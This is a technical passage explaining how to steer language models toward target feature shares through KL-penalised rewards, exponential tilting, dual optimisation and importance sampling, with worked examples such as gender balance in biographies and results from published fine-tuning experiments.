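As β shrinks towards zero, the penalised solution approaches the conditioned base model. At exactly zero, all compliant distributions are tied, so even a tiny penalty matters because it determines which of them is best. If the reward for violations is instead set to minus infinity, the solution is exactly the conditioned model for any positive β. In this sense, a hard constraint is an infinitely strong preference combined with a preference for staying close to the base model.

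Khalifa and colleagues compared these objectives on 17 pointwise constraints: nine single words, four word lists and four classifier labels. The model trained on the reward alone reached high compliance early in training but moved very far from GPT-2. For the label "very positive", it produced strings such as "High quality performance high quality performance product".

They also tried using a(x) b(x), the unnormalised form of the target, as the reward. The average of this reward is highest when the model always produces the single most likely compliant text, so maximising it does not reach the target. All 10,000 texts sampled for "very positive" were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism.

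Daniel Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 version of reward with a KL penalty did better on average but was unstable. For the "very positive" constraint, two texts still made up 7,978 of the 10,000 samples. The optimum of this objective keeps the base model's proportions among compliant texts, and a model that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly towards the conditioned distribution did not collapse this way. The repetition therefore probably came from the training procedure, not the objective.

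### Rewarding a share of one half

Fixed rewards for biographies of women and men cannot make an even split the best outcome. Letting the reward vary from text to text doesn't help. Take any distribution with half women, and write it as an equal mixture of its biographies of women, p_w, and its biographies of men, p_m. Its average reward is

½ E_{p_w}[r] + ½ E_{p_m}[r]

If a model that writes half its texts about women and half about men has the highest average reward that any distribution can reach, each half must also have that average, since neither can exceed it. A model that writes only the texts about women, or only those about men, then scores as well as the balanced model. Maximising a reward for individual texts therefore cannot, on its own, single out the 50% share.

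With a KL penalty, the objective is no longer a straight line in the share, because the divergence is a curved function of the share. If every biography of a woman receives a reward R and biographies of men receive none, the solution is the tilt with λ = R/β. The even split in the running example needs λ = ln 9, so the right reward is R = β ln 9, or 0.22 if β is 0.1. With this reward, the usual KL-penalized objective gives exactly the information projection.

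The catch is that this reward is right for only one base share:

| Women under the base model | Women with λ = ln 9 | λ needed for half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 2.94 |
| 7% | 40% | 2.59 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 69% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 90% | 0 |

When a model answers prompts, the base share of women in its biographies differs from prompt to prompt. A reward that balances biographies in general would leave women at 32% of sports biographies and push them to 90% in a topic that was already balanced.

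Errors in λ also matter more here than for a nearly hard constraint. A small change in λ moves a share s by s(1 − s) times that change, so the effect is largest when s is one half. If λ is too high by 0.5, a target of 50% becomes 62%, while a target of 99.9% becomes 99.94%. The trainer can therefore make violations rare with any sufficiently large reward, but needs a specific value to hit a proportion.

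### One multiplier per training example

In constrained learning, where "pointwise" means a limit on the loss at almost every training example, the same contrast between constraint and preference takes another form. The aim is to minimise an average loss, ℓ₀, while keeping another loss, ℓ, at or below a limit ε on each example separately. The usual method attaches a multiplier wᵢ ≥ 0 to each of the N examples and works with

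(1/N) Σᵢ [ℓ₀(i) + wᵢ (ℓ(i) − ε)]

Training adjusts the model to lower this sum. It also raises the weight wᵢ when example i is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when example i is under. The weight on a difficult example keeps growing until the model meets the limit or conflict with other examples prevents it from doing so.

A constraint on the average loss uses one multiplier, w, for all the examples. Suppose there are two examples, one with a loss 3 units under the limit and the other 1 unit over. Their average is 1 unit under, so the average constraint holds and its multiplier falls. If each example had its own multiplier, the second example's would keep rising. A fixed penalty is even cruder than the average constraint, because the trainer chooses one w in advance and never changes it.

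If a feature can only be 0 or 1, requiring its average to be 1 means every output must have the feature, because no output can score above 1 to make up for a 0. A limit on average loss is weaker because losses well below the limit can offset others above it, so the average can meet the limit even when the worst cases far exceed it.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, compared the three approaches on small language models. Because the training problem for a neural network is not convex, they added a squared penalty to the sum above, which makes the multipliers more dependable. Storing one extra number per example had no noticeable effect on training time. They studied three tasks:

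- **Ranking passages.** A model scores ten passages for a search query. The relevant passage must beat each of the others by a set margin, and subject to that the model should favour short passages.
- **Calling tools.** A model chooses between answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and reporting that it lacks the right tool. The correct behaviour must have a high enough probability and each wrong one a low enough probability, while the model stays close to a reference model.
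- **Refusing harmful requests.** A standard refusal must be likely enough for every unsafe prompt and unlikely enough for every safe one. The objective is to stay close to a helpful reference model on ordinary instructions.

The table gives the average constraint loss in the worst 5% of test examples and the average objective. Lower is better for both, but the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Measure | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Pointwise constraints |
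|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Worst 5% | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Ranking | Objective | 33 | 42 | 8.2 |
| Tools | Worst 5% | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Tools | Objective | 8.2 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Refusals | Worst 5% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Refusals | Objective | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Separate multipliers shrank the worst violations in all three tasks, and the difference was very large in ranking. They also improved the objective in ranking and refusals. Hounie and colleagues write that the objective improved in all three tasks, but on tool calling it was 7 with the average constraint and 7.5 with separate multipliers, a gap within the variation between runs.

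They also conclude that larger fixed penalties do not reduce large violations, but their full ranking results are less clear-cut. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 cut the worst violations from 112 to 21, although the objective rose from 44 to 81. A strong enough uniform preference does reduce violations on the difficult examples, but it also applies to all the easy ones, where making it stronger doesn't help.

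On tool calling, pointwise constraints mainly made performance more even across categories. Llama-3.2-1B trained with an average constraint scored 87 out of 100 at recognising that no suitable tool existed but only 60 at asking follow-up questions. With pointwise constraints, it scored 79 and 77. A rival method of preference training had a higher average across categories than pointwise constraints, 80.1 against 78.5, but scored 73 on follow-up questions.

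The two methods' results on refusals are closer than they appear in the table. The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, refused none of the harmful test prompts. Pointwise constraints raised this to 99.8%, and a judge model preferred the new model's answers to ordinary instructions over the starting model's 45.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A sufficiently tight average constraint reached 100% refusals with a win rate of 41.2%. Hounie and colleagues attribute the pointwise method's advantage of about four percentage points in win rate to a much smaller divergence from the reference model, but they give the divergence of the average-constrained model as about 5 in one place and 0.17 in another, so the explanation is doubtful.

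They also tested a softer version in which any example may exceed its limit, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. An infinite penalty weight restores the hard constraint, while a finite one makes it a strong preference again. As they lowered the weight in three steps, refusals fell from 99.8% to 73.0%, 49.3% and 21.0%, while the win rate recovered to 49.9%.

Boero and colleagues soften the constraints by capping the multipliers, which has the same effect as a fixed penalty for each unit by which a constraint is exceeded. They tested this on a classifier that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a programming task. The training data contained far fewer tasks from the HumanEval collection than from MBPP, and the HumanEval examples received larger multipliers. Compared with ordinary training, the capped version raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% in relative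 terms and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%.

### What a guarantee on every example covers

A limit that holds on every training example can still fail on new data. Boero and colleagues illustrate this with a number θ that should be as close as possible to 1 but must not exceed x, where x varies between 0 and 1. If the limit has to hold for every possible x, θ must be 0. A learner who sees only a sample sets θ to the smallest x in it. After 1,000 examples, about one new x in 1,000 will be smaller than θ, violating the limit.

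Their corresponding theorems for learning in general show that, under technical assumptions, a model that meets the limit on all its training examples will, with high probability, meet it on all but a small share of new data points. That share shrinks as the training set grows. The result is weaker for neural networks trained with multipliers. At least one model that minimises the weighted sum has this property, but training may find a different one.

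Hounie and colleagues prove no such bound for their own fine-tuning method and instead rely on tests with held-out data, which gave mixed results. On one safety dataset, pointwise constraints changed the losses on the training prompts but barely changed those on new prompts, and the researchers used a different dataset for their refusal experiment. On a set of preference pairs, the method ranked 5% more training pairs correctly than a competing method, but the two tied on the test pairs.

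The guarantee also applies to losses, so a model can meet it and still write a bad text. In the agent experiment, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5 when the multipliers had no cap, but at a loss of 1.5 the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of only 22%. Similarly, if a standard refusal must have a probability of at least 0.9 for every unsafe prompt, a model could meet this requirement on every prompt and still respond in some other way one time in ten.

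## How are the coefficients found?

We found the coefficient of the exponential tilt for "half women" with one line of algebra. With several features, the equations have to be solved together, because changing one coefficient also changes the moments of correlated features. They also contain sums over all possible texts, which nobody can compute for a real language model. The usual approach is to replace the equations with a single function to maximise, then estimate that function from a sample of texts.

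### The dual problem

Write p_λ for the tilt with coefficients λ, whether or not it meets the targets. Its normalising constant is an average over the base model, Z(λ) = E_a[exp(λ·φ)]. The function to maximise is

g(λ) = λ·μ̄ − log E_a[exp(λ·φ)]

Maximising g is the dual of the original problem. The original has one unknown for every text, and the dual has one for every constraint. To see that they share a solution, let p be the information projection. The calculation behind the Pythagorean identity gives, for any λ at all,

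D(p‖a) − D(p‖p_λ) = Σₓ p(x) log (p_λ(x)/a(x)) = λ·μ̄ − log Z(λ) = g(λ)

D(p‖a) is fixed, so g is largest when D(p‖p_λ) is zero, which happens when p_λ is the projection. This maximum equals D(p‖a), the smallest divergence from a among distributions that meet the targets.

The slope of log Z(λ) with respect to one coefficient λᵢ is

Σₓ a(x) φᵢ(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z(λ) = E_{p_λ}[φᵢ]

so the slope of g is μ̄ᵢ − E_{p_λ}[φᵢ], the target moment minus the current one. If the tilt produces too few women, the slope is positive and the coefficient should rise. At the top all the slopes are zero and all the moments are on target.

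The second derivative of log Z(λ) with respect to λᵢ and λⱼ is the covariance of φᵢ and φⱼ under p_λ. The curvature of g along any direction v is therefore minus the variance of v·φ. Since a variance is never negative, g is concave, so it has no lower peak where a search could get stuck.

The best distribution is unique, but more than one set of coefficients can produce it. Suppose the publisher uses one feature for women and another for men, and every biography is about one or the other. Adding 1 to both coefficients multiplies every weight by e. The normalizing constant Z grows by the same factor, so the distribution doesn't change. Smith and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no linear combination of the features is constant.

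Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to choose a step, can diverge even when the function is concave. In the running example, g(λ) = 0.5λ − ln (0.9 + 0.1e^λ), it goes from 0 to 4.44, then to −0.23, then to 5.40, moving ever farther from the correct value of 2.20. Halving the step whenever g fails to rise fixes this, and in the example half of the first step leads to 2.22.

### One feature, and the older route for several

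For a single 0/1 feature with base rate m, the tilt multiplies the odds m/(1 − m) by e^λ. Setting the result equal to the target odds and taking logarithms gives

λ = log (μ̄/(1 − μ̄)) − log (m/(1 − m))

The coefficient λ is the log-odds of the target rate minus the log-odds of the base rate. For "half women" this is 0 − ln(1/9) = ln 9. Getting the word "Wikileaks" into half of GPT-2's texts would take a λ of 9.43.

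When there are several features, the formula cannot be applied to each one separately. If half of the biographies must be about women and half about sports, it gives coefficients of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for women and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for sports. Used together, these produce only 44% women and 42% sports, because women are scarce among the base model's sports biographies, so raising one feature's share lowers the other's somewhat. The coefficients that meet both targets are 2.51 for women and 1.76 for sports.

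In 1972 John Darroch and Douglas Ratcliff published generalised iterative scaling, a method that finds the coefficients by repeatedly comparing each moment with its target. When the features are non-negative and add up to 1 in every text, the update adds log (μ̄ᵢ / E_{p_λ}[φᵢ]) to each coefficient. With one feature for women and one for men, the first update adds ln 5 and ln (5/9), a difference of ln 9, and meets both targets. Overlapping features need many rounds. Stephen Della Pietra, Vincent Della Pietra and John Lafferty removed the requirement of a constant sum in 1997. Every round still needs the current moments, so iterative scaling does not avoid the sum over all texts.

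### Estimating the moments from one sample

Khalifa and colleagues find the coefficients in four steps:

1. Draw N texts x₁, …, x_N from the base model. They used 20,000.
2. Give each text the weight wⱼ(λ) = exp(λ·φ(xⱼ)).
3. Estimate the moments by the weighted average μ̂(λ) = Σⱼ wⱼ(λ) φ(xⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(λ).
4. Adjust λ by gradient descent to shrink the squared gap, ‖μ̄ − μ̂(λ)‖², which is the sum over the constraints of the squared distance between target and estimate.

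Importance sampling uses the weights to estimate averages under the tilt p_λ without sampling from it. An average under p_λ equals an average under the base model with each text x weighted by p_λ(x)/a(x) = exp(λ·φ(x))/Z(λ). Z(λ) is unknown, but it is the same for every text, so dividing by the total weight cancels it. Because of this division, the method is called self-normalised importance sampling.

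Suppose a sample of 1,000 biographies contains 100 about women. With λ = ln 9, each biography of a woman has a weight of 9 and each of the others has a weight of 1. The estimated share of women is then 900/(900 + 900), or one half.

The language model has to generate the texts only once, because changing λ changes the texts' weights but not the texts or their features. Everything after the first step is arithmetic on stored numbers, which takes little compute.

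Smith and colleagues start from the same kind of sample but use it to estimate the dual:

ĝ(λ) = λ·μ̄ − log ((1/N) Σₙ exp(λ·φ(xₙ)))

This is the exact dual for a base model that produces only the N sampled texts, each with probability 1/N. It is therefore also concave, and standard convex solvers can maximise it. Its slope is μ̄ − μ̂(λ), where μ̂(λ) is the same weighted average as in the third step above. Any λ that reduces the squared gap to zero also maximises ĝ, so both methods solve for the same coefficients.

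### Why the squared gap is harder to minimise

The slope of the squared gap is −2 Cov(λ)(μ̄ − μ̂(λ)), where Cov(λ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the weighted sample. The slope of the dual is the gap alone, μ̄ − μ̂(λ), without the covariance factor. For one 0/1 feature with a current share s, the extra factor is 2s(1 − s), which is nearly zero when s is close to 0 or 1. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes λ up or down for "half women", with a minus sign for down.

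| λ | Share of women | Pull from the dual | Pull from the squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.072 |
| 2.20 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 85.8% | −0.36 | −0.087 |
| 6 | 97.8% | −0.48 | −0.020 |
| 10 | 99.96% | −0.50 | −0.0004 |

At λ = 10 the share is almost as far from its target as it can be, yet the slope of the squared gap is nearly zero. The squared gap is not convex, since it levels off near 0.25 on both sides of its minimum. With the step size of 0.5 that Khalifa and colleagues list, getting from λ = 10 down to 3 takes about 4,900 steps using the slope of the squared gap, but about 30 using the slope of the dual.

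Rare features cause the same problem at the start of optimization. If one text in 10,000 has the feature and the target is one half, raising the share to 40% from λ = 0 takes about 20,000 steps when optimizing the squared gap and about 40 steps when optimizing the dual.

As long as no feature is redundant in the sample, the covariance matrix is invertible at every finite λ, so the slope can be zero only where the gap is zero. This rules out false minima at finite λ, so the main risk is that gradient descent can take a very long time to cross a plateau.

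Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) use the better-behaved objective in a later toolkit, *disco*. They fit λ by minimising D(p‖p_λ), where p is the projection. By the identity above, this is the same as maximising the dual, so the gradient of the divergence is the current moments minus the targets.

They also extend the method to models that answer prompts, using one set of coefficients for all prompts and a target for the average over them. This is weaker than requiring each prompt to meet the target, because a single coefficient, like a fixed reward, cannot bring every base rate to the target. If two equally common prompts lead to 5% and 50% women under the base model, the coefficient that brings their average to 50% leaves them at 19% and 81%. For children's stories about people in various professions, Smith and colleagues set a separate target of gender balance for each profession.

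### When to stop

Khalifa and colleagues stop adjusting λ once the squared gap is below 0.01. With a single constraint, this allows an error of up to 0.1, or ten percentage points. In the running example, gradient descent from λ = 0 would stop as soon as the estimated share of women passed 40%, with λ at about 1.8 instead of 2.2. If a property has a base rate of 1% and a target of 10%, the squared gap starts at 0.0081, so the target would count as met before the first step.

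With several constraints, the tolerance applies to the sum of the squared gaps, so four moments could each be off by five percentage points. The rule only limits the error, and a particular run may end well below that limit. A tighter rule would take very little extra computation, since most of the computation goes into generating and scoring the texts, which is already done by then.

### How accurate are the estimates?

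Coefficients that fit the sample perfectly still have some error, because the sample only approximates the base model. Smith and colleagues prove that the estimated coefficients are consistent, meaning that they approach the true ones as N grows, provided that the targets lie strictly inside the feasible set and no features are redundant. At each λ, the sample average in ĝ approaches the true average in g. Because the functions are concave, ĝ then approaches g uniformly over bounded regions, so the peak of ĝ approaches the peak of g.

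They also derive the size of the error. For one 0/1 feature with base rate m, the standard error of λ is approximately

1 / √(N m(1 − m))

The target does not appear in it. The closed form explains why: the only thing the publisher has to estimate is the base rate.

With 1,000 texts and a base rate of 10%, the standard error of λ is 1/√90 ≈ 0.105. Near one half, the share moves a quarter as much as λ, so its standard error is about 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. For example, a sample with 90 women instead of 100 gives λ = 2.31, and the tilted distribution then has 52.9% women. This error can only be detected with fresh texts, because λ is fitted to make the share in the weighted sample exactly 50%.

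Khalifa and colleagues drew 20,000 texts, which would give the share in this example a standard error of 0.6 points. Their stopping rule could therefore add far more error than sampling does.

A common summary of the loss from weighting is the effective sample size:

(Σⱼ wⱼ)² / Σⱼ wⱼ²

The effective sample size is N if all the weights are equal and close to 1 if one text has nearly all the weight. For 100 weights of 9 and 900 weights of 1, it is 1,800²/9,000 = 360, or 36% of the sample. The estimated share of women is exactly as uncertain as it would be from 360 texts drawn directly from the tilted distribution, since the standard error is √(0.25/360) ≈ 0.026 in both cases.

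### Rare properties

Now suppose that only one text in 10,000 has the property, the target is again one half, and the publisher draws 10,000 texts, so the expected number of texts with the property is 1. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the expected number is c, the chance of drawing none approaches e^(−c), which is about 37% for c = 1.

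| Positive texts in the sample | Chance | Estimated λ | Share the tilt really has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | no finite estimate | – |
| 1 | 37% | 9.21 | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 8.52 | 33% |
| 3 | 6% | 8.11 | 25% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 7.82 or less | 20% or less |

Only samples with exactly one positive text lead to the right coefficient. The weighted sample shows 50% in every row but the first, so a publisher who got two positive texts could not tell from it that the true share is 33%.

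The effective sample size can also mislead here. Its expected value is about 4 texts out of 10,000, which would be a clear warning. But in a sample with no positive texts, all the weights are equal, so the formula gives its maximum of 10,000 even though the sample is the worst possible. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, object in general to judging convergence by a variance estimated from the same sample.

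The publisher would need about 900,000 texts to estimate λ as precisely as 1,000 texts did for women. Khalifa and colleagues report that drawing a million texts from the smallest GPT-2 took them roughly 48 hours, so this is feasible for a small model but takes a lot of computing time for one feature. It would be infeasible for a property found in one text in ten million.

### How many texts does a target require?

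Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, under a condition on the weights, a sample of about exp(D(p‖a)) texts is necessary and sufficient for importance sampling to be accurate. For large enough t, the estimate is accurate with exp(D(p‖a) + t) texts but not with exp(D(p‖a) − t). They also prove this for self-normalised estimates.

For pointwise constraints, exp(D(p‖a)) is the average number of draws needed to find one compliant text. That number is 5 for sports biographies and 12,500 for texts containing "Wikileaks".

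The rule of thumb applies when log (p(x)/a(x)) stays close to its average, D(p‖a), for texts drawn from the target. This condition fails badly for the rare property with a target of one half. The divergence is 3.9 nats, so by the rule of thumb about 50 texts should be enough, but 10,000 were too few. Half of the texts drawn from the target are 5,000 times as likely under it as under the base model, and the other half are half as likely, so no text has a log ratio close to the average.

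Beh and colleagues replace the rule with an exact condition. For this problem, it means that the estimate of Z becomes reliable if and only if p(x)/a(x), for a typical text from the target, is negligible compared with the number of texts drawn. A ratio of 5,000 is not negligible compared with 10,000 texts. For a single rare feature, counting the expected positive texts is a safer guide than exponentiating the divergence.

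The exponential growth is most useful as a warning when there are many constraints. In one simulation, Smith and colleagues used k independent 0/1 features, each with a base rate of 0.5 and a target of 0.8. Each feature adds 0.193 nats of KL divergence, which multiplies the sample size suggested by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule by 1.21. Each feature also multiplies the number of texts drawn per unit of effective sample size, shown in the last column below, by 1.36.

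| Constraints | D(p‖a), nats | exp(D(p‖a)) | Draws per effective text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 320 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 19.3 | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹³ |

With 100,000 samples and 30 constraints, the effective sample size is about ten, which is smaller than the number of coefficients to estimate. With more than 30 constraints, Smith and colleagues found that the sample usually gave no finite solution for the coefficients. No single target is extreme, but this base model would extremely rarely produce a sample in which every share is 80% at once.

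The last two columns differ because they measure the weights differently. The effective sample size depends on the average squared weight, which a few enormous weights can dominate. The divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, which, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains, reduces the influence of those large weights. The number based on squares is never smaller than the one based on the divergence and can be arbitrarily larger. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the number based on squares often needlessly pessimistic. With 30 constraints, however, log (p(x)/a(x)) typically varies by about 3 nats around its average, a factor of 20 in the weights, so 320 texts would be too few.

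### Sampling from a better model

Nothing forces the publisher to draw the texts from the base model. With another model q as the proposal distribution, the weights become

w(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) / q(x)

and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The publisher must be able to compute q(x), which is easy if q is itself a language model, and q must be able to produce every text that the target can. The *disco* toolkit accepts any proposal of this kind.

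The number of texts needed then depends on D(p‖q) instead of D(p‖a), and Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest choosing the available proposal with the smallest D(p‖q). Suppose, for the rare property, that q matches the base model except that 10% of its texts are positive. The remaining problem is then the same as for women in the running example, and 1,000 texts are enough instead of 900,000.

A real proposal, such as the base model with a prompt that mentions the wanted word, will also differ from the base model in style and subject, so the ratio a(x)/q(x) will vary from text to text and add more noise. A proposal close to the conditioned base model must produce many positive texts. Beh and colleagues show that the share of positive texts is at least exp(−D), where D is the divergence of the conditioned model from the proposal, which gives at least 13.5% when D is 2 nats. However, a high share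 does not imply that the proposal is close to the conditioned model. A model that keeps printing one sentence with the word "Wikileaks" produces only positive texts but is useless as a proposal.

Another way to reduce the divergence is to approach the target gradually. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends this approach, called tempering, when a large enough sample is out of reach. For 100 features with targets of 0.8, the publisher could raise every coefficient from 0 to its final value of ln 4 in ten equal stages. Each stage's distribution would diverge from the previous one by at most about 0.24 nats, compared with 19.3 nats for a single step. But each stage needs texts from the previous stage's distribution, so someone has to train a model to produce them or find another way to sample them.

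Tempering helps less with a single rare word. The first stage still samples from the base model, where only 1 text in 10,000 contains the word, and it needs enough of these texts to estimate their share. A prompt or an already modified model can produce them with less computation.

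## When does a target have no solution, or no finite coefficients?

No distribution meets some lists of target moments. For some other lists, a closest distribution exists but is not an exponential tilt with finite coefficients, so the search for coefficients never converges. Whether a target has a solution, and whether its coefficients are finite, depends on where it lies relative to the feasible set, which contains every list of moments that some reweighting of the base model can reach.

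### The shape of the feasible set

With one feature for sports and one for women, every biography sits at a corner of a square: (1, 1) for a sportswoman, (1, 0) for a sportsman, (0, 1) for a woman in another field and (0, 0) for a man in another field. The moments of a distribution are the average of these points, weighted by their probabilities. All the weighted averages of a set of points make up its convex hull, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The feasible set is therefore the convex hull of the feature vectors of all texts the base model can produce. In the running example, it is the whole square, so every pair of shares is attainable.

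That includes 90% sports and 90% women. At most 10% of the biographies can be about something other than sports, and at most 10% about men, so at least 80% must be about sportswomen. The base model writes about sportswomen only 1% of the time, but that is enough for a solution to exist. The closest distribution has 80.5% sportswomen, 9.5% sportsmen, 9.5% other women and 0.5% other men. Its coefficients are 4.33 for sports and 5.08 for women, and its divergence from the base model is 3.45 nats.

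Now suppose that the base model never writes about sportswomen, and produces 20% sportsmen, 10% other women and 70% other men. Losing the corner (1, 1) shrinks the square to a triangle, in which the shares of sports and women add up to at most 100%. No reweighting can reach the target of 90% each, because those shares add up to 180%.

Whether a target is feasible depends on which texts have nonzero probability, however small. Even if only one biography in a million is about a sportswoman, the feasible set is the full square again, and the target of 90% each has a solution at a divergence of about 10.8 nats.

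Since a neural language model normally gives every text a nonzero probability, the feasible set also includes combinations of features found only in garbled texts. In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, a text counts as being about a woman if enough of its pronouns are female, and about sports if it contains a word such as "footballer". A nonsense string containing "she" and "footballer" would therefore pass as a biography of a sportswoman. A target can be feasible even if it can be met only by generating nonsense, though the divergence would then be very large.

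Some sampling methods make certain texts impossible to generate. Khalifa and colleagues measured the share of their model's biographies that were about women using nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, in this case those with a combined probability of 90%. Any text that needs a discarded token can't be generated, so the feasible set can shrink.

### Outside, on the boundary and inside

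We can tell these positions apart by giving each feature a weight vᵢ and scoring every text x by v·φ(x). Any distribution that meets the targets has an average score of v·μ̄.

If some v gives every text a score below v·μ̄, the target is outside the feasible set, because an average cannot exceed all the numbers that go into it. In the triangle, v = (1, 1) gives each text a score of at most 1, while the target of 90% each requires an average of 1.8. The dual function g(λ), whose peak normally gives the coefficients, then has no peak, because it keeps rising along v. In this example, it rises by at least 0.8 for every unit step.

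The target is on the boundary if some v gives no text a score above v·μ̄ but gives at least one text a lower score. As with a pointwise constraint, the low-scoring texts must then have probability zero. "Every text must be about sports" is the simplest example, but a boundary target need not contain a 0% or a 100%. Take the base model without sportswomen and ask for half sports and half women. With v = (1, 1) the target score is 1, which is also the maximum, and men in other fields score 0. They make up 70% of the base model's output, and all of them have to go. The closest distribution consists of half sportsmen and half women in other fields, at a divergence of

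0.5 · ln (0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln (0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.26 nats

An exponential tilt can only approach it. With coefficients L for sports and L + ln 2 for women, sportsmen and women in other fields have equal shares, and the share of men in other fields is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4e^L). This share shrinks as L grows but never reaches zero. Along the same path the dual is

g = 1.26 − ln (1 + 1.75e^(−L))

which creeps up towards 1.26 and never gets there. Khalifa and colleagues expect such runaway coefficients mainly with hybrid constraints, and they cut them off at a threshold, which they consider good enough.

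At every other point of the feasible set, the coefficients are finite. Take any direction v in which the scores of texts differ. Some text x′ scores more than v·μ̄, and keeping only its term in the normalising constant gives

g(tv) ≤ −t (v·φ(x′) − v·μ̄) − log a(x′)

The right-hand side falls without limit as t grows. A concave function that eventually falls in every such direction has a maximum, and the coefficients are the values at which it is reached. Points of this kind form the relative interior of the feasible set. In Smith and colleagues' geometric description, the line segment from any other attainable point to the target can be extended slightly past the target without leaving the set.

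Targets estimated from data can easily lie on the boundary of the feasible set. If a publisher measures how often a rare word appears in 500 real reviews and none contains it, the target is exactly zero. Straszak and Vishnoi (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Distributions*, point out that averages of observed samples may lie on or extremely close to the boundary, even when the feasible set is a well-rounded shape.

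### Features that duplicate one another

With one feature for women and another for men, many pairs of coefficients produce the same distribution. Every text has feature values (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the feasible set is the line segment between those points. A segment has no interior in the plane, so the condition for finite coefficients uses the *relative* interior, which here is the segment without its endpoints. The target "half women, half men" lies in the relative interior, so it has finite coefficients, though they are not unique.

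When features are redundant, a small error in the target can also make it infeasible. A target of 50% women and 49% men is infeasible if the two shares must add up to 100%. Similarly, three mutually exclusive categories that cover all texts cannot each have a share of 33%, because the shares would add up to 99%. Leaving out one of the redundant features prevents this failure and makes the coefficients unique.

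### Four professions that add up to 100%

Khalifa and colleagues set four targets for their biography model: 40% science, 40% art, 10% business and politics, and 10% sports. The base shares were 1.5%, 10.0%, 10.9% and 19.5%, respectively. No target is 0% or 100%, but the four sum to exactly 100%, which could put them on the boundary.

If the four categories cannot overlap, the targets lie on the boundary of the achievable averages. Each biography then belongs to at most one category, so its four features sum to 0 or 1, and the average of that sum can reach the target of 1 only if every biography belongs to a category. The 58.1% of base biographies that belong to none would need probability zero, and all four coefficients would diverge.

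The categories can overlap, however, because the detector for each is a list of words. The list for art includes "actress" and "singer", and the list for business and politics includes "journalist". One published sample describes an American "actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" who is also a journalist, which puts it in both categories. The lists also include words that appear in many kinds of life story, such as "student" under science, "officer" under business and "player" under sports.

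A single possible text in two profession categories moves the target from the boundary into the interior, because its feature sum of 2 can balance a text with a sum of 0. The target then has finite coefficients, though they may be large. If no text belongs to more than two categories, meeting the target requires the share of texts in no category to equal the share in two.

To see how large the coefficients can become, suppose that one base biography in 1,000 counts as both art and business, that there are no other overlaps, and that the base shares are otherwise those Khalifa and colleagues report.

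| Category | Base share | Target | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 6.07 |
| Art | 10.0% | 40% | 4.09 |
| Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 2.27 |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 2.12 |

The share of biographies without any of these professions falls from 58.2% to 3.6%. Sports has a positive coefficient even though its share must fall by half, because the tilt has to favour each of the four professions over having none. The overlap rate here is invented, and a higher one would make the coefficients smaller.

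### When the target is attainable but the sample says otherwise

In practice the coefficients come from a sample of texts, which takes the place of the base model. The sample's feasible set is the convex hull of its feature vectors. This hull always lies inside the true feasible set, and a target can be feasible for the base model but not for the sample.

Suppose the publisher draws only 100 biographies from the running example. The chance that none of them is about a sportswoman is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In such a sample, the target of 90% sports and 90% women has no solution. The target of half sports and half women has true coefficients of 1.76 and 2.51, but in such a sample it lies on the boundary, and the estimated coefficients grow without limit.

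Smith and colleagues state two conditions for the estimates to exist and be unique. The target must lie in the interior of the convex hull of the sampled feature vectors, and the covariance matrix of the sampled features must have full rank, which rules out redundant features within the sample. The second condition can fail even if the features are not redundant in the base model. For example, if no sampled text has a property and the target for that property is 0, every value of its coefficient fits equally well.

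The chance of such failures goes to zero as the sample grows, but with many features the sample may need to be very large. In Smith and colleagues' simulation with base rates of 50% and targets of 80%, 100,000 samples were usually too few for more than 30 features. Part of the difficulty is that if every feature has a share of 80%, the average sample must have 80% of the features, so at least one sample must have 80% or more.

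| Features | Required in at least one sample | Expected number of such samples in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5,500 |
| 20 | 16 | 590 |
| 30 | 24 | 72 |
| 50 | 40 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.00006 |

The samples must also surround the target in every other direction. With 30 features, this takes at least 31 samples, and most samples are far from the target. It is therefore unsurprising that failures became common well before the last column of the table dropped to 1.

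The same thing happened when Smith and colleagues tried to make two models that generate protein structures, Genie2 and ESM3-open, match the natural proteins in the CATH database. The models produced too few proteins rich in beta strands, a common form of folding in protein chains. Smith and colleagues defined 99 features, each with its own pair of cutoffs. A feature was 1 if the fraction of a protein in helices was at or below the first cutoff and the fraction in strands was at or below the second. The target for each feature was the share of natural proteins that met both conditions. With 2,500 samples, Smith and colleagues had to cut the features to 15 before the equation for the coefficients had a solution. The appendix gives the sample size for Genie2 as 25,000 instead, so it is unclear how many samples the 15 constraints needed for that model.

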